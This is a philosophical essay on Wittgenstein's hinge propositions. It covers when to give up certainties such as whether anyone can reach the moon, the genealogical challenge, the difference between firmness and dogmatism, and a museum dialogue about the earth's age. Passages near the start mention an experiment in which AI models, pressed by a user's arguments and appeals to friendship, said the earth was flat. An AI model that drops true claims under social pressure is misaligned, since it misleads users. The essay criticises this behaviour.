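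The user argued that a model can't check its own reasoning without relying on it. That may be true, but it applies equally to every belief, so it gives nobody a specific reason to give up the belief that the earth is round. The newer models could have avoided their mistake by accepting the whole argument and still saying that the earth is round.

### The riverbed and the moon

Wittgenstein thought it certain that nobody had been on the moon, so he would have found one of the five propositions absurd. A good account of keeping a hinge therefore also has to explain when one should give it up.

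In §§96–99 of *On Certainty*, Wittgenstein compares a world-picture to a river. Hardened propositions form the channel in which fluid ones move, but over time either kind can become the other. The bank is partly rock, which changes imperceptibly or not at all, and partly sand, which the water washes away in one place and deposits in another. The comparison describes how hinges change over the years, but it doesn't help a person decide when to give up a hinge that can change.

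The moon case is more helpful. In §106 a child repeats a man's story that he has been on the moon, and Wittgenstein tells the child that nobody can climb or fly there. In §108 he lists questions a moon traveller would have to answer, such as how he overcame gravity and lived without an atmosphere, and says no one could answer them. In §286 he imagines people who believe that people sometimes go to the moon. He says that they are wrong "and we know it", and that their system of knowledge is evidently much poorer than ours.

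He conflated the claim that nobody had been on the moon, which remained true until 20 July 1969, with the claim that nobody *could* go there, which was already false when he wrote. Engineers later sent people to the moon using the same physics that he thought ruled out the journey.

Suppose Ruth's grandmother accepted both claims in 1951. In 1957 the Soviet Union put a satellite into orbit, and in 1959 one of its probes struck the moon. In 1961 Yuri Gagarin circled the earth and came back alive. By then she had answers to the questions about gravity and air, because a rocket can overcome gravity and a traveller can carry air. She should have stopped thinking the journey impossible, but she would still have been right that nobody had made it. After three men flew round the moon in December 1968, whether anyone had landed there was something she would have to check in the newspaper.

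*Deep disagreements and the genealogical challenge* (Coliva 2025) describes this as the demotion of a hinge to an ordinary empirical proposition. The engineers answered the questions that people like the grandmother had thought unanswerable, so nobody had to convert her to a new world-picture. The believers in §108 can't say how anyone gets to the moon, so Wittgenstein was right to stand firm against them, though he would have been wrong to do the same against Gagarin.

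He says in §606 that someone else's having been wrong is no ground for any unsureness in his own judgement or actions. A general reminder that people make mistakes is indeed too vague to count against any particular hinge. But people have been far worse at predicting what no one will ever be able to do than at counting their own hands, so his mistake is a reason for caution about other hinges that predict this kind of thing.

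### Changing standards, authority and upheaval

The grandmother already trusted newspapers and physicists, but it is harder to know what to do when people disagree about what it is reasonable to trust. Wittgenstein says in §336 that what people find reasonable changes over time. He adds that in his own time very intelligent and well-educated people believed the biblical story of creation, although they knew other people's grounds for rejecting it. He asks whether anything about what is reasonable is objective, but doesn't answer.

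In §578, Wittgenstein imagines having to say "Teach me!" to a higher authority, but adds that his eyes would then have to be opened. An authority's bare word would apparently not be enough. Suppose Ruth is certain that the couple who raised her are her natural parents, and a letter from a stranger denies it. She can reasonably ignore the letter. Then her aunt shows her an adoption order and explains what happened. Ruth now understands why the family album has no photographs of her before she was six months old, which she had already noticed. She has a good reason to give up her hinge, and she can see how she came to be wrong.

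In §617 Wittgenstein describes a different case, in which certain events would tear him away from the sureness of the language-game, so that he could not go on with it. His *Philosophical Investigations* gives a simple example. If lumps of cheese suddenly grew or shrank for no obvious reason, weighing them to set the price would lose its point, even though nothing had shown the scales to be wrong.

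An event that makes someone give up a hinge is not always a reason to give it up. When Wittgenstein imagines throwing over his most fundamental judgements in §517, he says that it is beside the point whether he does so rightly or wrongly. A prisoner may lose her certainties after a week without sleep, even though her interrogator has not refuted any of them. Likewise, the appeals to friendship that led models to produce the claim that the earth was flat were not reasons to believe it. A person who begins to doubt a hinge should ask whether she has learned something or is merely worn out.

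### "You only believe that because of your upbringing"

The user in the experiment told the models that they affirmed things only because those things were in their training data. People are often told, similarly, that they believe things only because of their upbringing. John Stuart Mill wrote in 1859 that the same causes that make a man a churchman in London would have made him a Buddhist or a Confucian in Peking. Coliva calls this the genealogical challenge and asks when it should worry anyone.

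The challenge that someone holds a belief only because of who taught them or when they were born can't always be damaging. Most people believe Pythagoras's theorem only because a teacher taught it to them, but there is a proof, whether or not they remember it. The challenge is also harmless for what Coliva calls *de facto* hinges, which are empirical and can change with the evidence. The grandmother believed in 1951 that nobody could reach the moon because of when she was born, just as Dante knew nothing of America because of when he was born. Either could have learned better from evidence that later became available.

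*De jure* hinges, such as "There are physical objects", survive the challenge for another reason. Coliva counts this hinge as part of rationality itself, even though we accept it because we grew up among people who talk about physical objects.

Coliva thinks the challenge undermines "nurtured" hinges, such as "God exists". A believer may cite the Bible as God's revealed word, but this counts as evidence only for someone who already believes in God. An atheist who accepts only scientific causes likewise begs the question against the believer. Coliva argues that even an agnostic's position is not neutral. If someone's upbringing determines what they count as evidence on this question, and they know that their reasons are no stronger than their opponent's, then they don't hold their hinge rationally. Coliva adds that the hinge may still be just as important to them.

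Moral hinges vary in kind. Coliva likens "Slavery is wrong" to a *de facto* hinge, because people have given plenty of good reasons for it, and it doesn't matter that many ancient Greeks would have disagreed. "Eating meat is wrong" looks more like a nurtured hinge, though she suspects that vegetarians have the better arguments.

It is sometimes unclear which group a hinge belongs to. Coliva says that we have overwhelming evidence against the creation of the earth in less than seven days, so she thinks creation was a bad example for §336. But she also says that fossils count as evidence about the past only for people who already accept that the earth is not brand new. A creationist who thinks God made the rocks with the fossils in them could use this point against her. She can answer that most creationists trust fossils and documents about everything else, which is a good answer to them but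 not to the king.

Someone who wants to test one of her own hinges can ask whether a person brought up differently could come to share it using standards of evidence he already has. The belief that people have landed on the moon passes easily. If a hinge fails, she should stop claiming that her evidence settles the matter. It is less clear whether she should also stop believing it, since "There are physical objects" fails too.

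### Humility about a hinge

Johnson thinks a person can be humble about a hinge without becoming less sure of it. Such a person recognises that it is a hinge and that she did not earn it by reasoning. She also stands by it, and doesn't pretend it is an ordinary belief that a good argument might change. Johnson says that someone who debates a question that is not really open for her, and hides this, is debating in bad faith.

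Someone who doesn't recognize the limits of her ability to defend a hinge will keep giving reasons that play no part in why she holds it. But if she dwells on those limits too much, she will make the opposite mistake and stop arguing while she still has reasons to offer.

Keeping a hinge one cannot defend may seem dogmatic. Johnson replies that a dogmatist improperly refuses to follow the evidence, whereas someone who keeps a hinge isn't refusing to do anything, because nobody can lower their confidence in a hinge at will. But his own main example shows that this reply excuses too much.

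Derek Black grew up among American white nationalists. His father founded the movement's largest website, and Black learned as a child that everyone who wasn't a white European would eventually have to leave the country. Johnson suggests that these views were hinges for him. At college another student, Matthew Stevenson, invited him to his weekly Shabbat dinners and didn't argue with him at first. Black made friends there, and in time they discussed race. He eventually renounced white nationalism. Johnson concludes that including someone in a community can move a hinge when argument can't. In a shorter essay for general readers, Johnson recommends widening one's own circle for the same reason.

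Johnson's answer to the charge of dogmatism implies that Black was blameless until those dinners changed him, which is hard to accept. He may have been unable to drop his views by deciding to, but he was able to accept an invitation, and he could have listened much earlier to the people he wanted to expel. A person is responsible for what she does about a hinge even if she can't choose how certain it feels. The story also doesn't show that reasons were useless, since the discussions of race may have helped change his mind once he was willing to hear them. Johnson admits that opening oneself to other people's experiences is risky, because one's views may also change for the worse.

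### Telling firmness from dogmatism

When Ruth refuses to give up the earth's past and the sect leader refuses to give up his date, they may use the same words and feel equally sure. They differ mostly in what else they are prepared to say and do.

One can ask each of them what would count against the commitment. Wittgenstein says in §117 that if he claims everything speaks against his having been on the moon, he must be able to say what *would* speak for it. In 1951 the grandmother could have done this by describing a traveller who explained his journey. The sect leader should be able to say that he is wrong if the world still exists in July. If he answers that he would then recalculate, he has told his followers that no result will count against his prediction.

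What keeps the commitment in place also matters. In §144 Wittgenstein says that what lies around a belief holds it fast. Ruth's passport, her letters and what hundreds of people call her all support her belief about her name, and they would not all be wrong at once. The leader's date depends on one man's reading of one text. His followers all got it from him, even if they repeat it to each other every evening.

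Ruth admitted she couldn't find the false premise. A dogmatist in her place would probably have made up a bad objection or called her friend a fool. She should also accept the same reply from him. If he can't answer her argument and says he is surer of a commitment of his own, she may ask what makes him so sure, but she can't call him irrational just for saying it.

These signs work best for hinges like the one about the moon. They are less useful for telling Moore from the king, because neither can easily say what would count against his view of the past. The king can say that his belief also fits everything around it, and he may be as polite as Ruth about arguments he can't answer, so someone can show all the signs of warranted firmness and still be wrong.

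The stakes should matter too. Nobody will be worse off if Ruth is wrong about McTaggart, but millions of people would have lost their homes if Black's hinges had guided a government. Someone whose hinge could do that much harm to others should seek out people who reject it instead of waiting for an invitation from one of them.

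## Choosing and combining the replies in a conversation

Few conversations call for only one of these replies. A speaker may refuse a question, learn that there was a reason behind it, respond to that reason, and then admit that she has nothing more to offer. Her earlier replies also limit her later ones. If she has told a doubter that she *knows* the earth is old, she can hardly reply "Rubbish!" when he asks how she knows.

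### Keeping track of commitments

Douglas Walton and Erik Krabbe, who study arguments as exchanges of moves, track this with a commitment store, a running record of what each speaker has committed herself to, including what she has to defend. They took the idea from the philosopher Charles Hamblin and developed it in their book *Commitment in Dialogue* (1995). In *Commitment, Types of Dialogue, and Fallacies* (1993), Walton treats a commitment as something others can infer from what a person says and does, not as a private belief.

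Krabbe (1999), in *The Problem of Retraction in Critical Discussion*, distinguishes assertions from mere concessions. A speaker has to defend what she asserts if asked, but when she only concedes something, she lets the other person use it in his argument without having to defend it herself. Suppose Peter says that the fine skating weather will last, and Olga asks why. He asks whether she agrees that the almanac is right, and she says yes. He can't then demand her reasons, because she only granted him a premise for his argument.

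Some commitments are never stated. Walton and Krabbe place these on the "dark side" of the store, where other people can only guess at them. Hinges, such as the history teacher's belief that there was an earth in 1666, usually belong there. If a listener wants to know whether someone has such a commitment, Walton suggests asking, "Are you committed to this or not?"

Krabbe also describes axioms, which are concessions that both parties agree to leave alone throughout a dialogue. Anyone who withdraws one has left that dialogue, though he may start another in which it is open to discussion. For example, doctors in a medical discussion may take for granted a principle that philosophers would argue about. This fits the interrupting pupil quite well, because when he asked whether there was an earth in 1666, he stopped discussing the Fire of London and started a different conversation, which his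 teacher didn't have to join. But he and the teacher had never agreed on an axiom, and Wittgenstein denies that we chose the game we are playing (§317). Two people can also agree on an axiom that is false.

With commitments recorded in this way, the replies compare as follows:

| Reply | What it commits the speaker to | What the challenger may do next | What would show that it has failed |
|---|---|---|---|
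| Assertion | Defending the hinge if asked; "I know" also promises an account of how she knows | Ask how she knows, or use the hinge as a premise against her | He asks for grounds and she can only repeat herself |
| Refusal | Nothing new about the hinge, but she must listen if he brings a specific reason | Bring a reason, or drop the question | He brings a reason and she still refuses |
| Explanation | Showing him where his doubt stops making sense | Describe circumstances in which the doubt would make a difference | He can say what he would do differently, and can state his doubt without relying on the hinge |
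| Combat | The claim that his practice is mistaken, and the standards by which she judges it | Question her standards, or criticise her practice by his | His practice was never meant to do what she blames it for not doing |
| Persuasion | Being open about her method and about which parts of her picture rest on evidence | Look at things her way and still disagree, or try to persuade her | He sees nothing in the new picture, or accepts it only because he doesn't know how she brought him to it |
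| Holding on while conceding the argument | The hinge, and the claim that at least one premise is false | Ask why she is surer of the hinge, or give her the same reply | She can't say why she trusts the hinge more than the premises |

A speaker who holds on has to word the reply carefully. According to Krabbe, someone who concedes all the premises of an argument must also concede its conclusion, so a speaker who rejects the conclusion has to withdraw a premise. Ruth would break this rule if she conceded all five premises of the argument against the earth's past and still rejected its conclusion. She can instead concede that the conclusion follows and that she can't find the false premise. Krabbe's rule would still require her to choose a premise to withdraw, which seems too strict when she can't tell which one is false. But she does lose the right to rely on all five together in an argument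 of her own.

The order of the replies matters too. A refusal, unlike "I know", gives a speaker nothing new to defend, so she can easily follow it with any of the others. If she has said "I know" too hastily, she can take it back without giving up the hinge, since Krabbe allows a person to withdraw a statement as an assertion but keep it as a concession. She might say, "I shouldn't have said I know, because I can't tell you how. But I do rely on it." But it is easier to begin with something that commits her to less, such as a question.

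### Asking before answering

Wittgenstein might begin by questioning the man who denies that the earth existed before his birth (§238). He would need to because, if someone doubted whether the earth had existed a hundred years ago, he would not know what that person would still accept as evidence (§231). The person might treat an old document as decisive or as irrelevant. The questioning may not settle the disagreement. The man may turn out to be contradicting Wittgenstein's fundamental attitudes, in which case Wittgenstein would "have to put up with it" (§238).

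Wittgenstein doesn't turn this into a method, but one can build a short procedure from it:

1. Ask the challenger what he means and what he would accept as evidence.
2. Work out whether he wants information, has a specific reason for doubt, doubts everything of this kind, or relies on a rival practice.
3. Give him any grounds he can accept.
4. If the challenge remains, choose a reply.

A challenger who wants information usually needs only the speaker's grounds. So does one with a specific reason for doubt, though the speaker may find that his reason is good and that she should give up her hinge. If he would doubt any evidence, she can refuse when she is busy and explain when she has time. If he follows a rival practice, she can criticise it where it fails by standards he shares, or where someone may get hurt. Otherwise she can try persuasion. If he has an argument she can't fault, she can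 admit this and keep her hinge, provided she doesn't show the signs of dogmatism.

The opening question must not assume too much. Walton discusses the old example "Have you stopped cheating on your income tax returns?", which is reasonable only if the person has already admitted to cheating. "Why do you reject science?" has the same fault if a man has said only that the earth is young. He may never have thought of himself as rejecting science, and now he has to deny it or start defending it.

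The grounds a speaker offers must also suit the challenger. Bondy and Godden (2021), in *Introduction*, an overview of a collection of papers on disagreement, report Scott Aikin's view that choosing them this way is part of respecting other people's intellectual autonomy. A speaker may even argue from premises she rejects, because she is only using what the challenger has conceded. She should tell him that she rejects them, or he will think she believes them.

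### One claim, three challenges

Helen looks after a small local history museum. One afternoon a man called Paul comes in with his teenage niece, reads the label on a flint axe, and says it must be wrong because the earth is only a hundred years old.

"What makes you say that?" asks Helen.

"It's what they taught us at home. I've never looked into it. Isn't it right?"

"I don't think so. What would you go by if you wanted to check?"

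"Something people wrote down at the time, I suppose."

She fetches the parish burial register, which begins in 1741 and often gives the cause of death. She shows him how the handwriting changes whenever a new vicar takes over. A few pages in, he finds his own surname. "So it's nearly three hundred years old at least," he says. "How old is it really?"

"It's about four and a half billion years old. I can't show you that with anything in this room, but I can tell you how people worked it out."

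Paul is asking as a learner. He told Helen what he would trust, and she had it in a cupboard. She can't prove the much greater age on the spot and can only make a start. Turner and Wright give a similar example in *Revisiting Deep Disagreement*, the argument that everything alive today has a common ancestor that lived two or three billion years ago. Most educated people can reasonably accept it because of where it comes from, but they would need a serious course of study to judge it themselves.

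If Helen had said "Rubbish!", Paul would have gone home with his beliefs unchanged. He might also have concluded that the museum had no evidence for its labels.

He turns a few more pages. "But you're trusting the book," he says. "What if everything came into being a hundred years ago, with the book already written and people already remembering things?"

"Is there something odd about this book?"

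"No, I'd say the same about any book."

"Then it's no use my fetching another one. Why a hundred years, though? Why not this morning?"

"It could have been this morning."

"In that case you may never have asked me about the axe. You may only seem to remember it."

"I suppose so."

"Then I don't know what you'd like me to check, or what you'd let me use to check it. I can't prove that there was a past. I take it for granted, and so do you whenever you finish a sentence you've started."

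Paul is now speaking as a philosophical sceptic. Helen found that he had no particular reason to doubt the register, so she stopped offering documents and tried an explanation. Fetching an even older document, such as a medieval deed, would have been a mistake, because she would have accepted that a document could answer his question, and he could have asked the same thing about the deed. After a few more documents, he might fairly have thought that she had failed a test she had agreed to take.

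A weakness of her explanation is that Paul has to rely on a past of only a few seconds to finish a sentence, not several centuries. She could push him from a hundred years to this morning only because he had no reason to choose one date over another.

"I do have a reason for saying a hundred years," says Paul. "God made the earth a hundred years ago last spring. He revealed this to the founder of our church. He made it with the graves already full and the registers written."

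"So nothing in this museum could count against it."

"No. I grant you that it all looks old."

"Does it make any difference to what you do?"

"Not often. My doctor asked whether anyone before my grandfather had died young of heart trouble. I told him there wasn't anyone before my grandfather."

"Did God make illnesses that run in families?"

"He made everything just as if it had been going on for ever."

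"Then the register can help your doctor. It will be as good a guide as if those people had lived."

Paul thinks about this. "Yes," he says. "I suppose it would have to be."

"I think they did live," says Helen. "I think your founder was mistaken, and this register is one of my reasons, though I can see it isn't one for you. Shall I copy the page?"

Paul's position resembles that of the Catholics Wittgenstein describes in §239, who believe that a wafer completely changes its nature and also that all the evidence proves the contrary. More evidence of the same sort won't move someone who already grants that the evidence is against him. Helen therefore asked what his belief meant in practice and found that they both wanted to keep him healthy. She gave him a reason he could accept for consulting the register. Then she told him plainly that his church was wrong, without pretending that she had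 shown him this.

Her worst reply here would have been to repeat that his doubt made no sense. He had just told her what he believed, why he chose that date, and what he had said to his doctor because of it. If she had ignored this, he would have had no reason to go on talking to her, and his doctor would not have got the page.

### When to stop

Helen could have shown Paul tree rings or Roman coins, but he would have said that God made those too. When a challenger has an answer that would work equally well against any evidence of a certain kind, it makes sense to stop offering that kind.

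Campolo (2013), in *Argumentative virtues and deep disagreement*, thinks that people who follow Adams's advice to keep arguing as though a disagreement were not deep risk more than wasting time. On his account, we give each other reasons when something interrupts what we are doing together, and we draw those reasons from our understanding of what we are doing. Suppose two walkers come to a fork. One wants to go left for the view, but the other sees on her map that the left-hand trail is closed. They can settle this easily because they share nearly everything else. If one of them sincerely proposed to teleport out of the woods, the other would hardly know what reasons to give.

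According to Campolo, people who go on exchanging reasons in such a case harm themselves in two ways. They reach conclusions that have no proper connection with anything they understand. They also get worse at judging how much they share with others, as an archer's aim would suffer if he always shot blindfolded. Campolo also considers this a moral harm, because it alienates people from one another.

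When people reason together about something they don't understand, success can do more damage than failure. In an example from Campolo's *Treacherous Ascents*, some builders find a pack of wild dogs living in a half-finished house. They know nothing about wild dogs, but they work out a plan together, and it happens to get rid of the dogs. The builders may then put this down to skill and stop asking whether they know enough about a problem to reason about it.

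He also warns against creating agreement by describing a dispute in more general terms. Ronald Dworkin, for example, argued that both sides of the abortion debate value the sanctity of life but interpret it differently. Campolo replies that such a description may make people feel they have more in common without giving them any more to reason with. A manager can use the same method to make her employees feel so united with her that they never think of joining a union. Helen avoided this by finding a more specific point of agreement, that Paul's doctor could use the register, rather than telling him that they both cared about the truth.

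Godden (2013), commenting on Campolo's paper, compares Campolo's advice with Adams's. Campolo and Adams both prefer to settle disputes by reasons where reasons can work, but they differ about whether people can recognise a deep disagreement before they have tried every argument. Godden thinks people sometimes can, and cites Wittgenstein's lectures on religious belief, where Wittgenstein says that he can't contradict a person who believes in a Judgement Day, and that evidence for it would "destroy the business". Godden adds that people in a deep disagreement can still ask each other questions, tell stories and give reasons about other things.

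Campolo's claim that useless arguing damages people's skills is plausible, but he supports it by comparing reasoning with posture, golf and archery, not with evidence about people who argue. The archer comparison best fits someone who keeps giving reasons without noticing how the other person takes them. Helen kept asking Paul what he would accept, so she was practising the skill that Campolo fears we will lose. Arguing for a long time therefore seems less dangerous than arguing without asking what the other person would accept. A speaker can go on as long as she is learning something new about what the other person accepts. After that, she can leave the disagreement alone and change the subject, as Campolo suggests. If the two have to keep dealing with each other, one of them may have to start the slow work of changing how the other understands things.

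### Suspending judgement and finding common ground

Helen and Paul could also agree to suspend judgement about the age of the earth. Richard Feldman argues that this is sometimes the rational way to resolve a disagreement, even a deep one, although it leaves the issue open. In *Resolution of Deep Disagreement*, Henderson (2020) argues that it resolves very little. She borrows an example from Isaac Levi in which one person is certain of a claim, *h*, and another is certain that it is false. If both give up their certainty, all they agree on is the uninformative claim "*h* or not *h*".

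Henderson calls an argument productive if it increases the relevant common ground between the parties. By this measure, Helen and Paul made a little progress when they agreed that the register was a good guide to his family's illnesses, though they still disagreed about whether those relatives had lived.

Suspending judgement would also require Helen to give up many other beliefs. If she no longer believed that the earth existed in 1741, she couldn't treat the register as a record of people who died that year, and she would have to give up most of what she believes about the objects in her museum. Bondy and Godden report an argument by Klemens Kappel that would excuse her from suspending judgement. Kappel says that we should usually become less confident when someone disagrees with us, because the disagreement is a sign that we have misjudged the evidence. But it isn't a sign of this if the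 other person disagrees because he has different standards of evidence. Paul's belief in a revelation therefore gives Helen no reason to think that she has misread a date. The argument applies equally to Paul, though, so it doesn't establish which of them is right.

Common ground may exist but be hard to find. Henderson points out that people don't always know their own deepest commitments, and that these are entangled with many others. Paul had probably never considered whether his church's teaching allowed him to use old records, and Helen learned that it did only by asking what difference his belief made. Walton thinks a discussion can be valuable even if it settles nothing, because it helps people bring out commitments they hadn't noticed. He calls this its maieutic function, from the Greek for skill in midwifery.

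### Replying for the people who are listening

Paul's niece has heard the whole conversation and may not have made up her mind. The register, which Helen gave as one of her reasons, was no use to Paul, but his niece may trust old documents. Turner and Wright note that an argument can show that a view is at least reasonable, or exactly where two people disagree, without ending their dispute. Henderson describes Manfred Kraus's interest in the ancient sophists' practice of setting opposing positions side by side, even when they had little in common. This can make both clearer to an audience.

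An audience therefore changes which replies are worth giving. Criticising a rival practice by one's own standards becomes more useful, because some of the listeners may share those standards. Refusing becomes riskier, because the girl may think that Helen has no answer when she says "Rubbish!", whereas a colleague knows what she could have said instead. Helen should also be careful when she admits that she can't prove there was a past, and might add that Paul can't prove there were a hundred years of it either.

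The danger is that she will start performing for the audience. Walton says people in a debate mainly want to persuade a third party, and that the quality of their reasoning varies widely. In 1989 John Turner, the leader of the opposition in the Canadian House of Commons, asked why the finance minister didn't apply a proposed sales tax to all the lies his own party had told in the last election. Some members shouted their approval. Walton calls this a personal attack that contributed nothing to the debate about the tax, and says such attacks often turn a discussion into a quarrel.

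Helen could have made the girl laugh by asking Paul whether God had also made the dust on the shelves. Paul would then have had to defend himself in front of his niece, and would have been less likely to admit that the register might help his doctor. The girl might have learned that asking questions in a museum is embarrassing. She may have a question of her own, such as how anyone can tell that the axe is older than the register. Helen should answer it however the conversation with Paul has gone, because it is a request for information.
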